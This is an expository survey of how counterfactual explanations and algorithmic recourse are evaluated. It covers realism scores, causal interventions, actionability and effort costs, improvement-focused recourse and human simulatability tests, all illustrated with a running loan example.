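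Outlier detectors label a counterfactual as plausible or implausible by comparing it with the data. *CONFEX* (2025) uses the local outlier factor, which compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours, and reports +1 for a counterfactual consistent with the data and −1 for an implausible one. This binary score doesn't distinguish a slightly odd applicant from an absurd one. A point in a sparse region can also score +1 because its neighbours are isolated too.

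All these scores depend on the comparison group. Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, describe a house that a model values below £500,000 until it is given extra bedrooms but no extra floor space. The altered house may resemble houses in general, but it doesn't resemble those worth more than £500,000, so the target class is usually the better comparison group.

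*Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (2026) warns that optimising a single score can produce recommendations that score well but are implausible. Testers should therefore measure realism with a score that the method did not optimise.

### Reconstruction error

Van Looveren and Klaise introduced two scores based on autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then try to rebuild it. An autoencoder trained only on sevens rebuilds sevens well and other images badly. For a counterfactual c,

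IM1 = ‖c − AE_target(c)‖² / (‖c − AE_original(c)‖² + ε),

IM2 = ‖AE_target(c) − AE_all(c)‖² / (‖c‖₁ + ε).

Each autoencoder's subscript shows whether it was trained on the target class, the original class or all classes. ‖c‖₁ is the sum of the absolute pixel values, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Low values of IM1 and IM2 are supposed to be good. IM1 is below 1 if the target-class autoencoder rebuilds the image better than the original-class autoencoder does, and IM2 is low if the target-class and all-class autoencoders rebuild it similarly.

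In one example, a counterfactual "3" made from a 5 still looked like a 5 and had an IM1 of 1.81. A more convincing 6, also made from a 5, scored 1.04. That is still above 1, which means the autoencoder for fives rebuilt the 6 slightly better than the autoencoder for sixes did.

IM1 is a ratio of two errors, so it does not show how large they are. Errors of 1 and 2 give an IM1 of 0.5, and so do errors of 50 and 100, although in the second case the image resembles neither class. Reporting the two errors separately would show the difference. *DA-DGCEx* (2021) shows pairs of images in which the less realistic one has a much lower IM1.

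IM2 is worse than IM1. *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties* (Schut, Key and colleagues, 2021) compared real handwritten digits of the target class with random images from a different dataset. IM1 scores distinguished the two groups, but IM2 scores did not differ significantly. *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent, 2021) found that an almost black image got a better IM2 score than a recognisable 8, presumably because an image with little in it is easy to reconstruct.

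### A second classifier, and scores for images and text

Hvilshøj and colleagues propose checking whether a separately trained classifier, which they call an oracle, gives the counterfactual the same label as the explained model does. Adversarial changes tend to depend on the quirks of one network, so they should often fail on another.

The table compares three counterfactual methods on handwritten digits and, after the semicolon, photographs of faces. FID, the Fréchet inception distance, is the usual realism score for images. It passes real images and counterfactuals through a network and compares the means μ and covariances Σ of the resulting features:

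FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2√(Σ₁Σ₂)).

| Method | IM1 | IM2 × 100 | FID | Oracle agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for a near image | 0.99; 0.98 | 0.55; 0.47 | 50; 206 | 73%; 83% |
| Search guided by typical examples of the target class | 0.99; 0.99 | 0.53; 0.52 | 308; 484 | 38%; 33% |
| Generative network | 0.88; 1.03 | 0.17; 0.53 | 91; 98 | 93%; 90% |

Hvilshøj and colleagues judged the generative network's images the most realistic on both datasets. IM1 and IM2 also rank that network first for digits, but they rank it last for faces, where the methods' scores barely differ. FID ranks the near-image search first for digits. Only the oracle ranks the generative network first on both datasets. This match with the researchers' judgement is weaker support for the oracle than it looks, because they were judging their own method, and it explained a different classifier from the one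 used for the other two methods.

Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. When Hvilshøj and colleagues changed the pixel range of the same digits from [−0.5, 0.5] to [0, 1] and retrained the scoring networks, the generative method's IM2 × 100 rose from 0.17 to 1.47, and the oracle's agreement with the near-image search fell from 73% to 48%.

The oracle tests whether a change also works on another model, which is not quite the same as testing whether the result is realistic. A second lender's model trained on the same records would probably also approve an income of 50 with savings of 28.2, even if that combination is unrealistic. Two X-ray classifiers that both rely on a metal token would agree on an image with a token added. If only the explained model relies on the token, the oracle will reject a counterfactual that correctly reveals this reliance.

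FID compares whole sets of images, so a generator that ignored its input and produced good pictures of the target class would still score well. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) therefore recommends reporting FID with measures of closeness and validity, including agreement with an oracle.

For text, a tester can use perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts each word from those before it. Low perplexity indicates fluent text, but fluent text can still contradict itself, for example by describing a 26-year-old nurse with 30 years' experience. A judge can check for such contradictions, as the automated judge of the altered medical exam questions did, but the score then depends on the judge's knowledge.

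### Connection to real examples

A counterfactual may get its label because it falls in a small region of the input space where no data supports the model's decision. *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) defines a counterfactual as justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example of the same class without crossing a decision boundary.

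They approximate the path with a chain of sampled points, each less than a distance ε from the next and all with the same predicted label. To assess the risk for an input, they:

1. find the nearest correctly classified training example with a different label;
2. sample many points no further from the input than that example;
3. link neighbouring points that get the example's label;
4. look for chains from each group of points to a training example, widening the search if necessary.

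The input is at risk if at least one group remains unconnected. In data on reoffending, 81% of people were at risk under a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees), and on average 26.6% of the counterfactuals sampled around a person were unjustified. For Boston house prices, the random forest's figures were 63% and 16.0%, while a support vector classifier's were lower, at 29% and 6.1%. The test can miss a small unconnected region if it uses too few samples, or wrongly treat the region as connected if ε is too large.

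Laugel and colleagues then ran three published counterfactual methods on inputs where more than a quarter of the sampled counterfactuals were unjustified. On two small datasets, only 63% to 83% of the counterfactuals the methods produced were justified. On the reoffending and house data, the methods mostly avoided unjustified counterfactuals, with 84% to 100% justified.

Being connected to the data is also a much weaker requirement than being realistic. Our loan model approves everyone above a straight line, so a direct path joins any two approved applicants. The applicant with savings of 28.2 therefore passes the test, as would one with no income and savings of 74. For the same reason, every counterfactual for a logistic regression model passes. Laugel and colleagues mention early experiments suggesting that adversarial examples pass too. The test only detects counterfactuals in isolated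 pockets, so another score has to detect unusual cases that are connected to the data.

### How a realistic counterfactual can mislead

Many methods ensure realism by searching only among inputs that a separate generative model can produce, but this can conceal what the classifier has learned. In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) used three methods to change an image of a handwritten 9 so that the same simple classifier would label it a 7. One result was almost indistinguishable from the 9, another looked like an adversarial example, and REVISE, which searches with a generative model, produced a much more plausible 7. The classifier was highly confident that all three were sevens. Someone who saw only the REVISE image would think the classifier had learned what a 7 looks like.

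The same thing can happen with loans. Suppose a model ignores income and approves anyone with savings of at least 13.3. A generative model that has learned how savings depend on income will produce a counterfactual with savings of 13.3 and an income of 66.5. The counterfactual is valid and realistic, but the applicant will conclude that income affects the decision, even though the income change came only from the generative model.

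*Looking in the mirror* (2025) likewise criticises generative methods for images because their results often don't match the classifier's decision logic. According to *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025), a search that uses a generative model to stay among realistic images can still exploit local irregularities that don't represent how the classifier behaves more generally.

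### Sampling what the model associates with a class

Altmeyer and colleagues propose measuring a counterfactual's faithfulness by whether it resembles the inputs that the model itself associates with the target class. This is narrower than faithfulness in general, since any valid counterfactual is already a true statement about the model.

To find those inputs, they start from random values and repeatedly apply

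xⱼ₊₁ = xⱼ − (ε²/2) ∇E(xⱼ) + ε rⱼ,

where E, the energy, is minus the model's raw score for the target class, ε is the step size and r is random noise. Each step raises the class's score on average, while the noise keeps the samples varied. Unfaithfulness is the average distance from the counterfactual to these samples. Unrealism is the average distance to real examples of the class.

Their method, ECCCo, searches for a counterfactual with the desired label while penalising distance from the original, high energy and uncertainty about the label. ECCCo+ adds a mild restriction to the main directions in which the data vary. The table shows results for California house prices with two kinds of model: ordinary neural networks, and joint energy models, which learn to generate realistic inputs as well as classify them. Each cell gives unfaithfulness, then unrealism, and lower is better for both:

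| Method | Ordinary networks | Joint energy models |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' search | 4.04; 1.13 | 1.71; 0.99 |
| REVISE | 3.96; 0.58 | 1.39; 0.59 |
| ECCCo | 3.69; 1.94 | 1.40; 0.69 |
| ECCCo+ | 3.88; 1.20 | 1.28; 0.60 |

For ordinary networks, ECCCo reduces unfaithfulness by 9% compared with Wachter and colleagues' search but increases unrealism by 72%. For joint energy models, ECCCo improves both faithfulness and realism, and REVISE is about as faithful as ECCCo. These results support Altmeyer and colleagues' main claim that faithful counterfactuals are realistic when the model has learned what the data look like.

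ECCCo's lead in faithfulness is less impressive because its search lowers the same energy that is used to generate the samples for measuring faithfulness. The measure also separates methods poorly on handwritten digits, where counterfactuals for a simple network have an unfaithfulness score of 0.243 with ECCCo and 0.247 with Wachter and colleagues' search.

More basically, a classifier may not associate any definite set of inputs with a class. If we treat our loan score as the raw score for approval, each step of size ε²/2 = 1 adds 1 to income and 1.1 to savings, apart from noise. A hundred steps from (50, 10) lead to (150, 120), and further steps keep raising both values. The samples then depend on the starting point and the number of steps, and a true counterfactual just above the threshold counts as unfaithful because it is far from them. Limits on the features would help, but the tester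 chooses those. Altmeyer and colleagues noticed that ECCCo sometimes overshoots while lowering the energy. The measure also requires gradients, so it can't assess decision trees.

### Training a model to have realistic counterfactuals

If unrealistic counterfactuals come from the model, changing the model is an alternative to constraining the search. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, generate counterfactuals while a network is learning. Besides the usual penalty for wrong answers, the training objective includes

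E(real example of the target class) − E(counterfactual).

Minimising this raises the target class's score for real examples and lowers it for counterfactuals that don't resemble them. As the counterfactuals become more realistic, the two effects balance out. The procedure also reuses unfinished counterfactuals from early in the search as adversarial examples that the network must still classify correctly.

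The paper's headline figure, a fall in unrealism of up to 90%, comes from an artificial dataset of concentric circles. Measured by average distance to real examples, unrealism fell by an average of 15.6% over nine datasets. It fell by 10% to 11% on three of the four real tables and by 6% on handwritten digits, but did not change significantly on the fourth table, the Adult census data. A statistical measure of the difference between the counterfactuals and real examples showed larger improvements on the real tables, between 25% and 63%. On digits it showed a rise of 70%, but the standard error of 218 percentage points is too large for this to be evidence either way.

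The trained networks were also much more robust to adversarial attacks. Most lost little ordinary accuracy, but accuracy dropped substantially on one credit dataset. When the search could not change certain features, such as age, the changes needed were 18% smaller on average, but 18% larger on another credit dataset and 35% larger for digits.

Training also took longer, and the search for counterfactuals failed more often. Validity fell from 99% to 68% on the Adult data and from 100% to 72% on the credit card default data. The realism scores cover only valid counterfactuals, so they leave these failures out. Altmeyer and colleagues reply that longer searches would find more valid counterfactuals, and that the method is meant to remove unrealistic ones that need only small changes to the input.

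The paper compared its method with conventionally trained networks, which it describes as a weak baseline. It also tested the two new parts of the objective separately, and on two credit datasets the full method's counterfactuals were no more realistic than those from one part alone. Training on counterfactuals looks promising, but established methods for robust or generative training might achieve much of the same gain.

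### A bad explanation or a bad model

Whether an unrealistic but faithful counterfactual is a bad explanation depends on who it is for. An applicant needs a description of someone they could plausibly become, while a developer needs to know how the model behaves, including where it behaves badly. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that a counterfactual that changes a causally irrelevant feature may reveal a shortcut the model learned from its training data. Replacing that counterfactual with a more natural-looking one would hide the shortcut.

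*The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) sets a stricter standard for a related kind of explanation, which scores the importance of each pixel. It holds that an explanation must relate to the structure of the data as well as to the model, so a pattern unrelated to the data explains nothing, even if the model is highly sensitive to it. This standard is reasonable for someone who wants to know why the model usually succeeds, but someone investigating its failures needs to know about such sensitivity.

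An odd counterfactual doesn't prove that the model is bad either. A classifier has to give some answer even for inputs unlike any it has seen, and a wrong answer there does little harm if such inputs never occur in use. People can also mistake a useful signal for noise. Freiesleben describes work by Ilyas and colleagues (2019), who traced adversarial examples to features that predict the label well but that people don't use. However, *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) found that when the data contained spurious correlations, classifiers trained on realistic counterfactuals were more accurate than those trained on adversarial changes. Realistic changes therefore seem to contain more of the information that distinguishes the classes.

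A tester can gather evidence about which case applies by repeating the search on many inputs and on retrained copies of the model. If the same odd feature keeps reversing decisions, the model has probably learned it from the data, and the developer should find out whether it is a shortcut. If each search finds a different odd change, the model is more likely to be unreliable away from its training data. That unreliability matters if someone can produce such inputs, as an attacker could, or a loan applicant who follows the advice to save 28.2 thousand.

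## Checking that a person could act on a counterfactual

Even a realistic counterfactual describes only a form that the model would approve. To submit that form truthfully, the applicant has to earn more, save more or wait, and doing one of these things may change other entries too. Researchers use the term algorithmic recourse for actions that would reverse an unfavourable decision. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) notes that recommending such actions requires more causal knowledge than explaining the decision does.

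### Which features a person can change

Karimi and colleagues sort features by how they can change:

- Immutable features, such as race, never change.
- Mutable but non-actionable features, such as a credit score, change only as a consequence of something else.
- Actionable features, such as a bank balance, are ones that a person can set.

Even actionable features have limits on how and when they can change. Age can only rise, and a patient may be able to have heart surgery only after medication has controlled their blood pressure.

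The simplest actionability score counts the changes that break such rules. For n counterfactuals c₁ to cₙ,

violations = (1/n) Σᵢ (number of changes in cᵢ that break a rule).

Suppose a method suggests three alternative changes to our loan applicant: becoming two years younger, raising their credit score by 50 points, or earning 40 thousand more. If the rules forbid lowering age or directly changing a credit score, the first two suggestions violate one rule each, and the average is 0.67 violations per suggestion. The third violates none, although it requires an 80% pay rise. The credit score suggestion counts as a violation even if the applicant could achieve it by paying off a small debt.

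Ezzeddine and colleagues define actionability in this all-or-nothing way, as changing only features that the user can feasibly modify. A method that searches only among permitted changes automatically gets a perfect score, so the score reflects the rules more than the method. The benchmark *RecourseBench* (2026), for example, fixes sex and age in its census income data and leaves socioeconomic features open to change. Fixing age rules out advice to wait a year, even though waiting is sometimes the easiest option.

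General rules also don't account for differences between people. A parent of young children may be unable to work longer hours, while another applicant could easily do so. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) therefore gives each person their own hard constraints, which rule out some changes, and soft constraints, which make some changes count as more difficult.

### Advice as an intervention

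Karimi and colleagues argue that advice should be an intervention in a structural causal model. A nearest counterfactual can be used directly as advice only if the features it changes affect no other features. Otherwise, side effects can make the advice needlessly demanding or cause it to fail. In one of their examples, a model predicts a better rice yield at a higher altitude, so a farming team might move its paddy uphill. But the temperature drops by about 1°C for every 100 metres of elevation, so the predicted yield may not improve.

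They look for the set of actions A that minimises

cost(A), subject to f(x_A) = approval,

where f is the explained model and x_A is the person's features after the actions have had their effects. The actions must also be feasible, and x_A can be required to be realistic. Abduction, action and prediction give x_A. If each background factor is simply added to its equation, the three steps reduce to one formula for every feature that the person doesn't act on:

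new value = old value + fᵢ(new values of its causes) − fᵢ(old values of its causes).

The personal part cancels out because it is the same before and after.

In the loan example, raising income by d changes savings to 10 + 0.2 × (50 + d) − 0.2 × 50 = 10 + 0.2d. The score becomes 61 + d + 1.1 × 0.2d = 61 + 1.22d, which reaches 81 when d is 16.4, and savings rise by 3.3 as a result. The nearest counterfactual raised savings by 18.2, but if we count only what the applicant has to change directly, raising income takes the smallest change. Splitting the change between income and savings would require a larger total, because a thousand of income now adds 1.22 to the score and a thousand of savings adds only 1.1.

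An action can replace a feature's usual causes or add to them. Suppose the applicant earns 10 thousand more and a relative gives them 7.1 thousand. If the applicant still saves a fifth of their income, the raise adds 2 thousand to savings and the gift adds 7.1 thousand, bringing the total to 19.1 thousand, and the model approves the loan. If the calculation instead fixes savings at 17.1 thousand, it leaves out the 2 thousand saved from the raise, and the score is only 78.8, too low for approval. Karimi and colleagues leave the choice between these two calculations to whoever understands what the features mean.

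In a test on records of German loan applicants, the nearest counterfactual for a 32-year-old man who wanted $1,938 over 24 months was a man six years older. The easiest intervention was to wait one year and ask for $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. For 50 people whom the model rated as risky, following advice taken directly from counterfactuals required on average 39% more effort than the easiest intervention when the model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree.

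The method can't do worse than the counterfactuals, because its search includes the actions they imply, so these figures measure only the size of its advantage. They also depend on the causal equations, which Karimi and colleagues estimated by linear regression and then used to calculate the effects of the advice.

### When nobody knows the equations

If our applicant would save only a tenth of any extra income, raising their income to 66.4 would raise their savings to 11.6, and the model would refuse the loan with a score of 79.2. Saving 18.2 more avoids this risk because savings affect nothing else on the form. Raising income is therefore the smaller change, but recommending it requires knowing how income affects savings.

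Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) proved in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that if the features a person changes affect other features, nobody can in general guarantee that the action will work unless they know the true equations. Neither more data nor randomised experiments can provide that guarantee. For example, suppose that half of the people who take a training course get a pay rise, and so do half of those who don't. The course may make no difference to anyone, or it may reverse everybody's result. An experiment would give the same figures in both cases, but someone who got no rise without the course would have got one by taking it only in the second case.

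Karimi and colleagues therefore aim for advice that will probably work. One of their methods uses Gaussian processes to average over many equations that fit the data, which gives a range of possible results for each action. It accepts an action if

average score ≥ 0.5 + γ × (standard deviation of the score),

where γ sets how cautious the advice is. With γ = 2, an action with an average score of 0.62 passes if the standard deviation is 0.05, but not if it is 0.08.

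Their other method estimates an action's average effect on people who match the individual on the features that the action can't influence. This requires no assumption about the form of the equations, but the advice usually takes more effort to follow because it has to work for a group.

They compared the methods on simulated loan applicants with seven features. Each cell gives the share of advice that worked under the true equations, followed by its cost as a percentage of the features' ranges:

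| Causal model behind the advice | Logistic regression | Neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100%; 15.8 | 100%; 11.0 | 100%; 15.2 |
| Fitted linear equations | 19%; 15.4 | 80%; 11.0 | 94%; 15.6 |
| Fitted non-linear equations | 41%; 15.6 | 87%; 11.1 | 92%; 15.1 |
| Gaussian processes | 100%; 18.0 | 100%; 11.7 | 100%; 16.3 |
| Average over similar people | 94%; 23.7 | 95%; 12.0 | 100%; 17.9 |

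The fitted linear equations probably did so badly with logistic regression because the advice that requires the smallest change, like a nearest counterfactual, stops right at the threshold. For the random forest, the search tried only ten values per feature, so its advice often overshot the threshold and had some margin for error. The Gaussian processes provide a margin by design, which requires modestly larger changes.

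### Several causal graphs for the same data

Both methods assume that the causal graph is correct, but data often can't show which way an effect runs. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) gives a mortgage example in which savings may reduce debt, or debt may prevent saving. The easiest action that works under one graph fails under the other, but a slightly harder action that sets both savings and debt works under both.

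Li and colleagues start from a list of graphs that the data can't tell apart and fit Gaussian-process equations to each one. They then search for the cheapest action that passes under every graph, or under at least 80% of them. These are the results for 1,000 simulated people with 20 features:

| The action must pass under | People offered advice | Advice that passed a fresh check on the fitted models | Advice that worked under the true equations |
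|---|---|---|---|
| Every graph | 341 | 229 | 251 |
| 80% of the graphs | 436 | 436 | 184 |

The looser rule gave advice to 95 more people than the stricter rule but helped 67 fewer. It allows an action to fail under four of the 20 graphs, and one of those may be the true graph. However, a lender could run only the check on the fitted models, which makes the looser rule look perfect. On problems with three features, which were much easier, at least 93% of the advice worked under either rule.

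What people can change also matters. In a simulated loan problem with four possible graphs, Li and colleagues found advice that passed under every graph for 94% of applicants who could change their savings directly, but for only 20% of those who couldn't. As in our example, savings affect no other feature, so changing them has no uncertain consequences.

All of this assumes that the list contains the true graph and that no hidden factor influences several features at once. For instance, if an applicant's health affects both income and savings, every graph on the list could be wrong.

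### Effort that differs between people

Which action takes the least effort also depends on how the tester measures effort. *RecourseBench* uses the straight-line distance between the original and the counterfactual. This measure counts the 3.3 thousand of savings that follows from our applicant's higher income as added effort, although those savings take no extra decision.

Counting only direct changes is better, but it still treats an extra thousand in income and an extra thousand in savings as equally hard to get. Raising income is easier only if each extra thousand takes less than 1.11 times as much effort as saving a thousand (1.22 / 1.1). If someone finds it twice as hard, they would need 32.8 units of effort to raise their income enough and 18.2 to save enough, where one unit is the effort of saving a thousand, so saving is the better advice.

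*From Universal to Individualized Actionability* uses each person's weights to choose the advice but reports costs without them, so that it can compare people with different preferences. Our applicant's preferred advice looks worse on this unweighted cost, at 18.2 against 16.4 for the other advice. Unweighted cost therefore can't show whether personal advice suits the person better.

One way to estimate effort is to ask people which of two recommendations would be easier. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for turning comparisons into scores, assumes that

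P(A is easier than B) = e^(−cost of A) / (e^(−cost of A) + e^(−cost of B)).

*Learning Recourse Costs from Pairwise Feature Comparisons* (2024) infers the cost of each feature from choices between whole recommendations. Under its model, people should choose a recommendation with a cost of 1 over one with a cost of 2 about 73% of the time. The paper demonstrates the method only in simulation.

Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse*, found that methods based on this model did best, but only after language models supplied many more comparisons. The paper's four metrics test whether a cost function meets minimal requirements for a meaningful distance. A function could pass and still be wrong about how hard a change is for a particular person, and a language model's estimates of effort may be wrong in the same way.

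*Follow the Herd* (2026) estimates cost from what people do:

cost of moving from x to x′ ∝ −log P(x′ | x).

If 20% of people in our applicant's position reach an income of 60 thousand and 1% reach 90 thousand, the costs are 1.6 and 4.6. Nobody has to put a number on effort, but how common a change is doesn't always match how easy it is. People may rarely make an easy change because they have no reason to. The probabilities also come from observational data, so those who reached 90 thousand may have had advantages that our applicant lacks.

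### Approval without improvement

Our applicant could borrow 18.2 thousand from a relative, show it as savings and return it after receiving the loan. The model would approve the application, but the applicant would be no more likely to repay. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, call a changed decision "acceptance" and a changed outcome "improvement". In their example, a hospital screens visitors for Covid by their symptoms. An infected visitor may gain acceptance by taking cough drops, which suppress a symptom without curing the infection.

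König and colleagues therefore put the real outcome Y into the causal model and require

γ(a) = P(Y = 1 after the action | do(a), x) ≥ a chosen level.

Y = 1 is the good outcome, such as repaying the loan, and x is the person's features before the action. The search finds the lowest-cost action that meets this condition, so it recommends acting only on causes of the outcome.

Improvement also makes acceptance likely if the model's scores are accurate probabilities. The average score after the action is then γ. People whom the model accepts score at most 1, and those it refuses score at most the threshold t. If it accepts a share η, then γ ≤ η + (1 − η)t, which gives

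η ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t).

With a threshold of 0.5, a 95% chance of improvement guarantees at least a 90% chance of acceptance, but a 75% chance of improvement guarantees only a 50% chance. The scores stay accurate for a group of similar people if no hidden factors connect the features and the outcome and the model has seen enough cases like the new ones. A guarantee for one individual requires a model that also uses their earlier features and the action they took.

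König and colleagues tested this in four simulated settings. In the three where people could game the model, almost nobody improved by following ordinary counterfactuals or acceptance-focused causal advice. For a model that predicted programming skill, both methods recommended only changes to the applicant's GitHub profile, such as adding more commits, while the new method recommended a degree or more work experience. In the fourth setting, where every feature was a cause of the outcome, acceptance-focused causal advice led to improvement only about half the time, because it was designed to reach a score of only 0.5.

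Advice that leads to improvement usually takes more effort to follow, since earning a degree is far more work than making a few commits. But when König and colleagues trained other models on the same data, those models accepted people who had followed this advice about as often as the original model did, while they often rejected people who had followed the advice aimed at acceptance.

König and colleagues argue that a lender that promises to honour advice that doesn't lead to improvement is committing itself to wrong decisions, and that without such a promise applicants may waste their effort. This is a good argument for giving advice that leads to improvement when the model predicts something the applicant also wants, such as being able to repay. The argument is weaker when the model is unjust, and they accept that gaming may then be justified.

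Advice on how to improve also does not replace an explanation. If a model refuses someone partly because of their country of origin, the best way for them to improve their chances may be unrelated to it. To contest the decision, they still need to know that the model used their country of origin, so a counterfactual that changes an immutable feature is useful.

### When many people follow the advice

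If many applicants open extra credit card accounts to raise their scores, the accounts stop predicting repayment and the lender has to retrain its model. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) models this cycle. The lender gives advice, people act on it, their features and real outcomes change, and the lender trains a new model on the results. A model is stable if the new model is the same as the old one.

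With a linear score and costs that grow with the square of the change, the best action is

a = (κ/2) C⁻¹ Gw,

where w holds the model's weights, G adds up the effects of each action on all the features, C holds the costs, and a larger κ makes action cheaper. For our loan model, Gw is (1.22, 1.1). If income and savings cost the same, the advice splits the effort almost evenly between them, because squared costs make one large change expensive. The formula doesn't include the person's own features, so everybody gets the same advice, which is unrealistic.

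Models that accounted for people's responses predicted outcomes better than a model that did not, both on simulated loan data and on records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan. The advantage grew as action became easier. But on the simulated data, full retraining did not converge to a stable model when κ was 5 or more. A slower version that changed the model a little at a time made steady progress. The guarantee of stability covers only values of κ up to about 10⁻⁸, so it is almost irrelevant to these experiments.

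Avasarala and colleagues used real Taiwanese records, but they calculated people's responses from assumed costs and from causal effects estimated by regression. They also replaced the clients' recorded outcomes with scores from a logistic regression. The results show what would happen if people behaved according to the equations.

### Simulated applicants and real ones

The main experiments on causal advice, improvement and retraining all calculate the effects of the advice from equations. None followed refused applicants who acted on the advice and applied again. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can measure true success only when they know the equations that generated the data, which limits them to fully or partly simulated problems.

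Evaluation research more broadly has the same gap. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) sorts automatic metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups and classifies them by seven qualities, but actionability is not one of them. Kenny and colleagues (2026) wrote that nobody had seriously benchmarked cost functions from either a computational or a human perspective.

A few studies do involve people. *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse* (Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima, 2024) examined the untested assumption that people accept and act on the advice that requires the smallest change. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) had 41 participants consider credit scenarios over two days. Judging a scenario is much easier than earning 16.4 thousand more, so such studies can't show whether people would carry out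 the advice or whether it would work.

A lender could test this by randomly giving refused applicants one of two kinds of advice and recording how many in each group followed it, applied again, got a loan and repaid it. It would need to count everyone who received the advice, including those who gave up. Otherwise, very demanding advice could look good just because only the most determined people followed it. The lender wouldn't need to know the causal model. It would learn which kind of advice works better on average, but not whether a particular applicant would have done better with the other kind.

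## Testing whether explanations help people predict a model or find its faults

An explanation can describe a model correctly without teaching the reader anything. Simulation tests measure what readers learn by comparing how accurately people predict a model's outputs with and without explanations. The difference in accuracy shows how much the explanations improve simulatability.

In forward simulation, people study examples of the model's decisions and then predict its output on new inputs. In counterfactual simulation, they see one input and the model's output, then predict its output on an altered version of that input. For example, a loan officer might see that the model refused our applicant, who has an income of 50 thousand and savings of 10 thousand, and be asked whether it would approve the same person with an income of 65 thousand. The officer would have to guess from the refusal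 alone, but could work out that the model would still refuse if an explanation said the applicant needed 20 thousand more in income.

### Keeping other sources of success out of the score

People can predict a model well for reasons unrelated to its explanations. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran the first simulation tests to combine four controls against this:

- The explained examples are not the test items. LIME's explanations include the model's predicted probability, so anyone who saw one for a test item could simply read off the answer.
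- People first make predictions after seeing the same examples without explanations, because examples alone teach them something.
- The model is wrong on half of the test items. If a lender's model were right about 90% of applicants, an officer who was good at spotting who repays could predict 90% of its decisions while knowing nothing about it. On a balanced test, the same officer would score 50%.
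- People must answer every item. Otherwise, a method whose explanations cover only a few easy cases would look good.

In the counterfactual test, the explanation is for the original input, and the altered input has an even chance of getting the same prediction.

Hase and Bansal tested 32 students with some training in computer science or statistics, who made 2,166 predictions. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. Besides LIME, the methods were Anchor, which gives a rule under which the prediction rarely changes; Prototype, which shows the most similar known example; Decision Boundary, which edits the input step by step until the prediction flips; and a composite of all four. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, grouping the same predictions first by data and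 then by type of test:

| Method | Film reviews | Census records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

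Only two of these changes are statistically significant: LIME's on census records and Prototype's on the counterfactual test. If no method worked, we would expect one of the 20 comparisons to pass the 5% threshold by chance. But the margins of error are about 8 to 13 points, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

Participants saw the test items twice, and no group did both rounds without explanations. Practice may therefore account for some of the improvement between the two rounds, which Hase and Bansal attribute to the explanations alone. Forgetting may have reduced the gains in the forward test, since participants couldn't look back at the explained examples and some found them hard to remember.

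Students' ratings of the explanations did not predict how useful the explanations were. On film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 out of 7 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews* (2023) also found no general benefit from explanations in a later forward test, even though participants were repeatedly reminded to predict the model's output instead of giving their own opinion.

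### Precision and generality

Language models can explain their answers in words, and readers naturally apply those explanations to other questions. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. It answered "yes" and explained that people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect another "yes" when GPT-4 was asked whether pork belly is hard to find there, but it answered "no". The explanation was sensible and factually correct, but it gave the reader a false idea of how the model would answer a related question.

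To measure this, Chen and colleagues have language models write follow-up questions. People then decide what answer, if any, the explanation implies for each one. The two scores are

precision = (follow-ups on which the model gives the implied answer) / (follow-ups with an implied answer),

generality = 1 − (average similarity between two follow-ups with an implied answer).

Suppose an explanation implies answers to six of ten follow-up questions, and the model gives five of those answers. The explanation's precision is 5/6 = 0.83. If all six questions are about pork in Casablanca and their average similarity is 0.8, its generality is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. An explanation that applies to many foods and countries would have higher generality.

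Deciding what an explanation implies takes some judgement. One explanation compared the lifespans of monkeys and humans. Some annotators thought it implied an answer to whether turtles can outlive sharks, because the model would compare lifespans again. Others thought it implied nothing about turtles. Chen and colleagues told annotators to follow the explanation wherever it applied and to use common knowledge only to fill gaps.

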